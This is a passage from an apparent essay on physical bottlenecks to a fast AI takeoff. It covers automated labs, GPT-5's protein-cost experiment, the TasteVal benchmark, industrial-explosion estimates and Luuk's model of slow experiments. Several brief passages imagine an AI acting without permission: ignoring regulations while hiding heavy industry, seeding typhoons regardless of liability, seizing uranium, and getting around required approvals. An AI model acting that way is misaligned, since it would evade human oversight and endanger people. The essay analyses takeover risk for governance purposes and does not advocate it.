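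A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked all 43 compounds the team had claimed, including two made with human help. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Many of the targets were crystals in which two kinds of atom occupy separate positions in a fixed order. The same atoms can also share positions at random, and this disordered version can have a very similar X-ray pattern. The critics thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions. They also found that mixtures of known materials explained some of the patterns better than the target did.

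About two years after the announcement, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They had checked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which made the corrected total 36 of 57 targets.

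The two groups still apply different standards, since the Berkeley team counts a disordered version of a target as a success. The corrected paper is good evidence that robots can make a wide range of known or predicted materials with little help, at about two a day, but it doesn't show that they can discover new ones.

The robots made the samples in 17 days, but it took people about two years to settle what the samples were. If software misreads a certain kind of pattern, running more samples produces more misreadings. These mistakes can also affect later experiments, because the software chooses its next recipe partly from its identification of the previous product. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding other instruments, such as electron microscopes. These would make the results more reliable, but each extra measurement takes time.

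The A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. People still have to verify and interpret the results.

### Where the time goes in one cycle

The A-Lab's published settings allow a rough estimate of how long a cycle takes. This estimate assumes that the lab bakes eight samples at 1,000°C in one furnace and that the furnace takes five hours to cool, though the team did not publish the cooling time. It leaves out weighing, drying and grinding.

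| Part of the cycle | One mixer and one X-ray machine | Eight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time: mixing, 9 minutes per sample | 1 h 12 min | 9 min |
| Reaction time: heating | 3 h 4 min | 3 h 4 min |
| Reaction time: holding at 1,000°C | 4 h | 4 h |
| Reaction time: cooling | 5 h 10 min | 5 h 10 min |
| Measurement time: 8 minutes per sample | 1 h 4 min | 8 min |
| Total | 14 h 30 min | 12 h 31 min |

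The extra machines save two hours, or about 14%. A hundred more furnaces would let the laboratory test hundreds more recipes in the same twelve and a half hours, which is a great help if the recipes don't depend on one another. Other laboratories gain a lot this way, and one described in *The convergent laboratory* (2026) tested 30 catalysts in two hours. But if each recipe depends on the result of the one before, ten rounds in the A-Lab would take more than five days, however many furnaces it had.

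Better chemistry can cut some of the reaction time. The A-Lab heats its samples slowly at first, at 2°C a minute up to 300°C, so that phosphate ingredients have time to react before they evaporate. For a recipe without phosphates, heating at 15°C a minute from the start would save another two hours, as much as all the extra machines would.

The four-hour hold is harder to cut, because it was already too short for some materials. Slow reactions were the reason the A-Lab failed to make 11 of the 17 targets it missed. The team later made two of the 11 by regrinding the samples by hand and reheating them, or by using a higher temperature. A better recipe can also make a reaction go further in the same time. For one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the first recipes formed intermediate products that left little energy to drive the final step. The software found a route through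 a different intermediate that left almost ten times as much, and the yield rose by about 70%.

### GPT-5 and the cost of making protein

In biology, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists make a protein in a liquid mixture instead of in living cells. The mixture contains DNA with the instructions for the protein, the contents of broken-open bacteria (lysate), and many other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount of protein by its light.

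Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that GPT-5 designed six rounds of experiments over six months. Each plate had 384 small wells and held 78 recipes, each tested four times, alongside known amounts of the protein for comparison. The six rounds tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. OpenAI's public summary, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives larger figures of more than 36,000 reactions and 580 plates, which match the full report's totals for the whole project.

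The protein cost $422 a gram with the best recipe, 40% less than the $698 with the best published recipe, and the yield per litre was 27% higher.

Incubation accounted for very little of the six months. Plates usually incubated for 20 hours, so six rounds needed only about five days if all the plates in a round ran at once. The rest of the time went into preparing and running hundreds of plates, obtaining new ingredients and improving the process. The laboratory was sometimes so busy that plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. With more robots and faster preparation, the same six rounds could probably have taken only weeks, so extra equipment would have helped far more here than in the A-Lab example.

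Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' programs, bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and retested the best recipes in tubes by hand. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that the yields of identical samples on a plate could vary by more than 40%. The staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. By the rule of thumb for trial sizes, that cuts the number of repeats needed to detect a given difference to less than a fifth.

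It is hard to tell how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after the team had changed several things at once. It had given GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data, more detailed results and the paper describing the recipe to beat. People had also improved the DNA and the lysate, the two ingredients that made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and the standard workflow used less of both. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that produced more protein from smaller amounts of them. But the team did not give the same robots to human experts or to a simpler optimisation program, and it took the $698 figure from the published report rather than remaking that recipe alongside its own.

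The plates were the kind of fast test that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, but they did not reliably predict yields in larger containers. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in a small well. Another recipe yielded more than twice as much in the plates but slightly less in tubes. The gains also may not apply to other proteins. When the team tried one of its best recipes on twelve others, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see in a standard test.

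GPT-5 also suggested why some recipes worked, for example that a cheap additive called spermidine stabilises the cell's protein-making machinery. Smith and colleagues found its explanations plausible but thought they needed further experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a measurement of this kind shows whether a result occurred, not whether the model has correctly explained it. A wrong explanation may do no harm while the AI is adjusting one recipe, but it could mislead an AI that used it to design something quite different.

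### Tests against a comparison

Some more recent studies compare an AI's choices with people's or with chance. In a five-day chemistry experiment, an AI system called Óptima raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 tests. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports that this cost less and used much less starting material than a similar effort directed by people. The protein experiment lacked this kind of evidence, though one comparison can't show how often the AI would do better than people.

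Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested how well an AI agent chose which chemical samples to measure. They used stored results, so they could repeat the test without redoing the chemistry. The agent found the highest-yielding sample on about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 when the order was random. It needed about half as many measurements, but the samples already existed, so its choices saved no reaction time.

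Learned methods do not always beat chance. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) tested software that had learned from one set of data and then searched another. On chemistry data, the software needed 2.5 measurements on average to reach its target, compared with 5.7 by chance. On data from laboratory devices, two versions needed 3.2 and 3.5, compared with 3.2 by chance, because their earlier learning led to poor first choices. An AI's knowledge therefore speeds up a search only if the new problem is similar enough to the old ones.

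Controls can also stop an automated laboratory from building on a mistake. A Chinese news report, 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes a Google project that searched for molecules that recognise myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. The AI system seemed to have found a better molecule, but tests with controls showed that the molecule did not recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls the laboratory a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs and supervise the robots.

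### Choosing experiments better than experts

The best evidence that AI can choose experiments well comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model or training one from scratch. Each model designed its own experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single AI chip and could run only one experiment at a time.

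Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions. At least two worked on each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage may be small or large. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

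The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. The models succeeded mostly by combining and adjusting known methods. An AI reviewer checked 540 of their final solutions and found no component that was new to the research literature, but it found none in the experts' solutions either.

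One of the tests bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that a fast mind would use the time it spends waiting. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down predictions and decided what result would make it stop an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by 38%, though the confidence interval includes 0%. Across four settings, however, the more the model thought, the more efficient it was.

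### From computer tasks to physical experiments

All the TasteVal experiments ran on computers, where scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes and involved little noise. The result would carry over to physical work only if a laboratory could give an AI clear feedback about as quickly. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score, so the models had to judge their own progress. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had seen their scores. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, but the A-Lab shows how much can go wrong when a laboratory has no reliable test of success.

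The AI would also have to cope with more natural variability, which the models in TasteVal handled worse than people did. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. A cloud-seeding researcher who worked that way would mistake naturally wet storms for successes. This weakness looks fairly easy to fix, since the rule is simple and the models can already do the statistics, but each repeat in a physical laboratory takes time.

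A physical laboratory also has to carry out the plan correctly. TasteVal's coding agent could usually follow the model's instructions, but a robot may spill a sample or run out of powder. Over a year and a half, about 3.9% of the A-Lab's operations had a fault. An AI can work with that rate if it can recognise the faults, as Óptima did when a measurement failed partway through a run.

Choosing experiments well also helps more when there are many rounds. If the 2.3-fold advantage carried over in full, a search that took an expert ten rounds would take an AI four or five, which would save about three days in the A-Lab example. A year-long drug trial offers far fewer chances to learn from one result before choosing the next test. Researchers have begun to study such cases with *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents plan a year of slow, irreversible experiments with only four compartments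 to run them in.

TasteVal also gave every model its problem in advance, whereas a scientist has to decide which problems are worth years of work. A separate test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Experts' preferences can be wrong, so this is only a rough measure of judgement. A poor choice of problem can waste more time than a slow furnace, and it may take years of experiments to discover the mistake.

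## Expanding industry with technology that already exists

An AI could avoid much of the wait for experiments by building more of the machines people already know how to make. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output about once a year. Starting from today's economy, the first doubling of energy production would take four or five years. For both estimates, Binder assumes that robots can already do nearly all physical work. His calculation leaves out the experiments needed to make robots reliable enough to do so.

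### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that Forethought itself calls rough, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories. It divides the process into three stages:

1. People directed by AI. Workers carry cameras and microphones, and an AI advises them as they work and plans whole projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run companies and twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs.
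2. Autonomous robot factories. Robots replace the workers and make more robots. Forethought thinks the number of robots could double in about a year at first, whereas the most recent doubling took six years.
3. Nanotechnology. Tiny machines build a wide range of products. Small things can copy themselves quickly: rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Forethought therefore takes days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time.

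The first stage needs little new technology besides the AI, but the tenfold estimate looks too high. The best companies do well partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the gains from better companies and better workers counts some of the improvement twice. Doubling the workers in a steel mill also won't double the steel unless the mill has spare furnaces. Binder expects much less from better management. American factories at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output than average from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, which would add 10 to 20%.

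In the second stage, most of the factory equipment is familiar, but nobody yet has robots that can replace nearly all the workers. The third stage would need many new experiments. Living cells show that physics allows small machines to copy themselves, but nobody has built any that could make cars or computers.

Forethought checked its one-year figure for robot factories in two ways. First, American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so copying all of those would take about two years, or perhaps one if AI ran the factories day and night. Second, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months, though building new factories lengthens that considerably. Both checks treat industry as a whole, while Binder's calculation follows the materials and machines through each industry.

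### A doubling time of about one year

The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the ore, coal and electricity that go into steel. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, combined the tables for about 400 industries with data on the buildings and equipment that each one holds. He then looked for the fastest rate, g, at which all the industries could grow together if people consumed nothing. Each industry's output has to cover three uses:

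output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × buildings and equipment

In a simple example, an economy has one industry, which owns $100 billion of buildings and equipment and makes $100 billion of goods a year. If $30 billion goes on materials and $9 billion on replacements, the remaining $61 billion can become new equipment, so the growth rate g is 0.61 a year. The new equipment helps to make more equipment, so growth compounds, and the doubling time is ln(2)/g, or 0.69/0.61, which is about 1.1 years. The dollar amounts are invented, but 0.61 is the rate Binder found for the real tables when labour is free.

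Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to run extra machines. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. People would have a reason to reinvest much more if the economy could manufacture its own workers. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour workers around the clock would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

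In the table, the doubling time lengthens as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. In the right-hand column, every plant runs day and night except for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Today's working hours | Day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and the economy reinvests everything | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
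| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New buildings take six months to become useful, and equipment one month | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Consumption matters most, because an economy that reinvests half its output grows half as fast as one that reinvests all of it. Robot and computing costs matter much less. If they are ten times what Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours.

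None of this requires new science once the robots exist. Using a different method, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not.

These rates apply to an economy that already specialises in making machines. Machinery is about 1% of American output today and would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from today's economy to that one. If industry runs day and night, invests half its output and waits six months for new equipment, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. The number of robots grows faster because there are so few now. Without construction delays, it passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

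### Solar power that could double in weeks

Binder separately calculated how fast energy production could grow if engineers designed it for speed. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Large solar farms today have a payback time of about a year, mostly because their makers build them to last for decades.

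His minimal system would last one year. The panels are plastic film with two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots unroll the film on the ground and staple it down. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night, and an aluminium line carries the power 1,000 km. The whole system generates as much energy in 10.4 days as it took to make.

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. When an economy doubles every few weeks, most of its factories are new and have made few panels, so each panel has to carry a larger share of the factory's energy. Binder's figures lead to this equation:

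10.4g + 154g² = 1

Here g is the growth rate per day. The first term covers the energy in the power system and the second the energy in the factories. Solving for g gives about 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in making materials and building factories lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, it would be about a month even without those delays.

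Nobody has built this system. Researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. The best solar cells of this type are laboratory samples, and Binder relied on an AI model to estimate the size of the factories. Checking that a part lasts a year takes a year, unless a faster test can predict how it wears. The design can tolerate some early failures, though, because panels that failed after three months would already have produced several times the energy used to make them.

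Other industries would also have to keep up. With existing production methods, completely free energy would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains than solar film, and Binder thinks their production could be even slower to expand.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a calculation that falls between the one-year estimate and the solar design. It uses only methods that factories have used at some point since 1947. Older steel mills, for example, needed more workers but less equipment, which is an advantage when cheap robots can do the work. Automated companies could also do without offices and use machines that wear out sooner.

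| Claim | Doubling time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny machines copy themselves | Days or weeks | Living things do it, but no industrial design exists |
| Minimal solar power | About two weeks to a month | A design on paper, with parts untested at this scale |
| Best methods used since 1947 | Four to eight months | Industrial records, assuming capable robots |
| Methods of 2017 | About a year | Industrial records, assuming capable robots |
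| First doubling of energy production from today's economy | Four to five years | A model of the transition, assuming capable robots from the start |

The first two rows are about what physics permits, and the rest are about what known methods could achieve with the right workers. None of them is a forecast of what will happen.

### Making the robots reliable

In a reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said he assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete. Much of that research consists of physical tests. Tesla's work on its humanoid robot, Optimus, shows some of what these tests involve. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September 2026 that Tesla had raised production about tenfold in recent months but was struggling to build the robots reliably.

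Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). The hands broke, suppliers couldn't keep up, and the robots' AI performed badly on unfamiliar tasks. Tesla's target is 20,000 a week (Tangermann, 2026, *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*). Reaching it would take five or six more doublings of output. A month later the company was aiming to deliver robots to customers in late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the delay to the hands, durability and AI.

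A very capable AI might fix the third problem quickly, but durability takes time to measure. The robot maker Figure tested its second model at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where the robot loaded sheet metal for welding. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says full deployment began within ten months of the model first running, and that the robot worked for more than 1,250 hours. The forearm failed more than any other part, according to Assembly Magazine, and Figure used what it learned to design the next model.

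Those 1,250 hours are only 52 days of continuous work. Even if nothing had failed, engineers could be 95% confident only that the robot averages at least 417 hours, or about 17 days, between failures. A thousand robots could collect the same hours in 75 minutes, which would help find rare faults. But like a larger vaccine trial, this would not reveal slow harms, such as a joint that wears out after six months of use. Engineers can speed up some wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they first have to know which kind to look for.

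Each new task may need its own testing. After the American trial, BMW Group planned tests and then a pilot phase for a different robot that will help assemble batteries in Germany. An AI could copy what one robot learned to all the others, so later trials should go faster.

Binder has a good reply to the problem with hands, which is that a capable AI could do a great deal with crude grippers, and factories could attach tools directly to robot arms. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with simple hooks. Tesla's difficulties are therefore weak evidence against automation in general. But a factory full of simpler machines would also have to run for months before anyone knew how often it broke down.

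### Starting up factories and supply chains

A finished factory rarely works at full speed on its first day. Engineers run it, look for faults, fix them and run it again. Binder includes this delay in his third part, and a simple version of his calculation shows its effect. If equipment takes L years to become useful, and the economy would grow at rate a without any delay, the actual rate g satisfies

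g = a × e^(−gL)

A one-year start-up delay lengthens a doubling time of ten and a half months to about 17 months, and a doubling time of four months to about ten. The faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more a delay slows it proportionally, so start-up delays do more to rule out doubling in weeks than doubling in a year or two.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder assumes that AI could match the fastest construction on record and cut start-up times to about a third. He keeps some physical minimums, such as the time concrete takes to harden and furnace linings take to cure. Chip factories also produce many faulty chips at first. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, so if engineers needed six full production runs to find the faults, each depending on the last, the search would take 18 months. Cutting each run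 to 30 days would reduce this to six months. Engineers can shorten the search further by testing chips partway through production.

One reader suggested that a shortage of chips could delay the whole expansion. Binder doubts it, because chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, and industry could build extra chip factories to make up for long delays. He concedes that he hasn't studied the problem in detail and that it might not be visible in his tables if chipmaking is grouped into a larger industry. Input-output tables describe supply chains that already work, so they cannot show whether a new supplier's bearings will crack or how many attempts it will take to find the cause.

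The economists Jones and Tonetti use past growth to make a related argument, that tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving ones limit total output. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer when labour is the limit, but extra workers can't make a durability test finish sooner.

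### Materials, competition and permits

Binder doubts that mineral shortages would stop the expansion. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would have a small effect. Copper is one of the harder cases. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would require mining about as much again. He estimates that each tonne would then take 1.4 times as much mining equipment as it does today, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size. However, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

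Oil is scarcer, since people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable. The rest could not support an economy five times as large with today's methods. If plants run day and night, switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, so giving up fossil fuels could slow growth by more than this.

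Permits could take more time than construction. For example, deep-sea mining could supply large amounts of nickel and cobalt, but Binder reports that it has been held up by a lack of international rules rather than by a need for better technology. His third part assumes no regulatory delay, so its estimates of four to eight months describe what industry could do if governments allowed it.

He expects competition to push them in that direction. If one American state banned robot factories, companies would build them in another, and a country that banned them would fall behind countries that allowed them. When output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it leaves open how long governments would hesitate, and a few years' delay would matter a great deal to people trying to prepare. An AI acting without permission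 could ignore the rules, but it would have trouble hiding heavy industry such as steel mills.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks Binder's analyses "say very little about its likelihood". He is right, because Binder's calculation only gives the growth rate if robots can replace workers, owners reinvest much of the output and governments allow it. Estimating the probability of an explosion requires estimating how likely each condition is. The economics review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence was unwarranted while the effects of regulation and physical bottlenecks remained uncertain.

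Given Binder's work, anyone who accepts that robots will soon do nearly all physical work but expects growth to stay at a few per cent a year still has to explain what would hold it back. A shortage of minerals or slow construction would not be enough to keep growth that low.

### Power and experiments from more factories

Known technology could give an AI, or the people who control it, a great deal of power within several years of robots becoming reliable, even before the whole economy had doubled. In Binder's model, the output of metals and machinery grows much sooner than that of energy, and a government could use the early output to make drones or artillery shells, whose designs already work. Existing factories could start making some of these goods immediately. Gaining a large industrial advantage within months would be harder, because new plants take time to build and start up.

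More factories would also make more experiments possible. Forethought suggests that progress on some technologies may not speed up until an industrial explosion is under way, because researchers lack the equipment to test them. With ten times as many radars, gauges and aircraft, researchers could study seeded storms over ten times as many mountain ranges. New chemical plants could make thousands of candidate materials at once, and robots could build particle accelerators that no government would pay for today.

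In the early years, equipment for experiments would compete with new factories for the same steel, machinery and electricity. An AI would have to choose between building more copies of the machines it had and running experiments that might lead to better ones. If it chose the experiments, it could run far more of them at once, but patients in a year-long drug trial would still have to take the drug for a year.

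## What the cases show about fast physical takeoff

The cases differ greatly in how long researchers must wait for a test. A test takes half a day for a powder in an automated laboratory and a year for a drug for scarred lungs, while hurricanes eligible for seeding occur about twice a year. The table compares the cases on six things that affect how fast an AI could learn from experiments. In its second column, a value of 1 means the effect equals one standard deviation of the outcome.

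| Case | Effect ÷ standard deviation | Time per test | Tests possible in a year | Scope for parallel tests | Quality of simulation | Who can refuse permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter cloud seeding | 0.1–0.2 | Hours, once a storm arrives | About 20 storms per pair of ranges | More ranges, if they respond alike | Good for natural snow, doubtful for seeding | Local and national governments |
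| Weakening hurricanes | 0.8, if seeding had worked as hoped | About a day | About 2 storms under the 1969 rule | A few more storms in the Pacific | Good for forecasts, unproven for interventions | Governments of threatened coasts |
| Weather forecasting | Not needed, as the error is plain to see | Up to 15 days, or seconds on old data | 1,460 six-hour steps, plus 58,000 old ones | The whole planet at once | Very good for a few days | Hardly anyone |
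| COVID-19 vaccine | Very large (11 cases against 185) | 18 weeks | 2 or 3 trials in a row | Tens of thousands of volunteers | Poor for the whole body | Regulators and volunteers |
| Dexamethasone | 0.07 | 28 days per patient | About 28,000 patients | 176 hospital organisations | Poor for the whole body | Hospitals and patients |
| Lung-scarring drug | About 0.6, if the early result holds | 52 weeks per patient | Less than one full trial | More patients and more drugs | Poor for the whole body | Regulators and patients |
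| Nuclear weapons | 4 or more | Seconds, after months of building | About 3 new designs, at Livermore's best pace | Many small experiments, few full tests | Good close to past tests | Governments that hold the material |
| A-Lab powders | Large, if the software reads the pattern correctly | 12 to 15 hours | About 600 rounds | Hundreds of furnaces | Fair | The laboratory's owner |
| Factory robots | Large for output, small for rare faults | Minutes for a task, months for wear | Two six-month wear tests in a row | Thousands of robots | Weak for slow wear | Governments and landowners |

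Where researchers compare a treated group with an untreated one, two of these columns give a rough waiting time. If d is the effect divided by the standard deviation and n is the number of cases a year, then

years of waiting ≈ 32 / (d² × n)

The 32 is the 16 from the rule of thumb for trial sizes, doubled to cover both groups. For hurricanes, d is 0.83 and n is 2, which gives 23 years. For a 10% increase in snow at Wyoming's pace, d is 0.2 and n is 20, which gives 40 years. Dexamethasone's d was much smaller, about 0.065, but British hospitals enrolled patients so quickly that the formula gives only 14 weeks.

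A weak effect is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when cases are also scarce, as they were for cloud seeding. Most weapons have obvious effects, so they can be tested with few cases. But the formula gives the wait for only one answer. A technology that needs ten answers, each depending on the last, requires ten waits in sequence, each at least as long as a single test.

The need for permission would limit some AIs more than others. An AI that did not care about liability could have seeded Pacific typhoons too. A refusal to hand over enriched uranium would have been harder for it to get around, because it would have had to seize the material or make its own.

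### Where the shortcuts worked and where they failed

Yudkowsky and Soares describe six ways to need fewer or shorter tests. Each has worked in at least one of these fields and failed in another.

- Reuse old data. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on forty years of past weather and hardly had to wait for new storms. NOAA's files on cloud seeding are much less useful, because many lack proper maps.
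- Find a faster test. Antibody levels can stand in for a long trial when scientists judge a new version of a vaccine. In GPT-5's protein experiment, the quick test in small wells was misleading.
- Run many tests in parallel. RECOVERY got its answer quickly by enrolling patients at many hospitals at once. Extra patients can't shorten the year that each person in the rentosertib trial has to spend taking the drug.
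- Combine several tests in one. RECOVERY compared several treatments with the same usual-care group. In the protein experiment, the team changed so many things at once that it is hard to tell which of them produced the savings.
- Build faster instruments. Sensitive radar let the Idaho team watch seeding make snow, which decades of snowfall totals had failed to establish. In the A-Lab, faster machines would save little, because the furnace takes up most of the time.
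- Build for every likely answer. The Manhattan Project did not know the best way to enrich uranium, so it built plants for three methods. The designers of Castle Bravo could not prepare for a reaction that they had left out of their calculations.

Several of the successes depended on slow work that people had already done, so a superintelligence would gain most from these shortcuts in fields that people have measured well. In a new field, its first technology would probably take much longer than later ones.

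### Luuk's model of skill and waiting

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, published a mathematical version of the experimental bottleneck in November 2026. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats research as a search through a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive. With probability b, which stands for its skill, an agent picks the best hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise it picks one at random, which is productive with probability r. Its overall chance of picking a productive hypothesis is

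chance = b + (1 − b) × r

Skill affects which hypothesis an agent tests, but every test takes the same time, so one agent's speed advantage over another is the ratio of their chances of picking a productive hypothesis. If half the hypotheses are productive, a perfect agent (b = 1.0) has a chance of 1 and an ordinary agent (b = 0.1) has a chance of 0.55, which makes the perfect agent 1.8 times as fast. It is 6.9 times as fast if 5% are productive, and 9.2 times if 1% are. As the productive share, r, approaches zero, the advantage approaches 1.0/0.1, or ten, which it can't exceed however hard the problem is.

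In Luuk's main simulations, agents searched through 100 real hypotheses, a tenth of which they already knew to be true, and 900 useless ones. They could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Each test took 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. The perfect agent needed 9.4 units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. The ordinary agent needed about 90 and 8,750.

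For the perfect agent, both results amount to about nine tests in a row. The physical search took nearly a hundred times as long because Luuk set each physical test to take a hundred times as long, so the gap mostly reflects his assumption. The ceiling of ten also depends on his choice of 0.1 as the ordinary agent's skill. If human scientists had a skill of 0.01, the ceiling would be a hundred. Nobody has measured this for physical research, though on TasteVal's computer-based problems the best AI model was 2.3 times as efficient as human experts.

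The fixed time per test in Luuk's simulation is a bigger problem, because it rules out the replies that Yudkowsky and Soares make. If the first three of nine physical tests led to an instrument that made the rest ten times as fast, the search would take 360 units of time instead of 900. Luuk answers that a new instrument needs slow tests of its own before anyone can trust it. He is right about that, but he concedes that later tests could then be much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

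His agents also test one hypothesis at a time. With a thousand laboratories, even an unskilled agent could test every available hypothesis at once, and its search would last only as long as the longest chain of dependent steps. Luuk correctly replies that parallel tests often can't shorten such chains. He adds that an AI would need a lot of resources and permissions to run the tests.

An AI might also skip some tests. Luuk counts a hypothesis as knowledge only after an experiment has confirmed it. His example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But someone who wants a device to work can act on a well-supported belief before it is confirmed. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test of the design.

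Luuk's conclusion also allows a faster takeoff than it seems to. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes between minutes and a couple of weeks, and slow if it takes months to years. If an AI gained great physical power in two years, the takeoff would be slow by his definition, but most people would have very little time to prepare.

In one version of the simulation, Luuk made ten of the digital tests require approval, so that each took 20 times as long. An agent with a skill of 0.9 then needed 51.5 units of time to finish instead of 10.5, almost five times as long. The ordinary agent needed only about 60% longer, because it was already spending most of its time on useless tests. Luuk concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems can do and find out, and worry less about limiting their intelligence. Required approvals could slow a superintelligence more than they slow people, provided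 that it can't get around them.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) look at research as a whole and reach a much faster estimate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. They calculate that this would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, allowing for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI raises research effort ten-million-fold.

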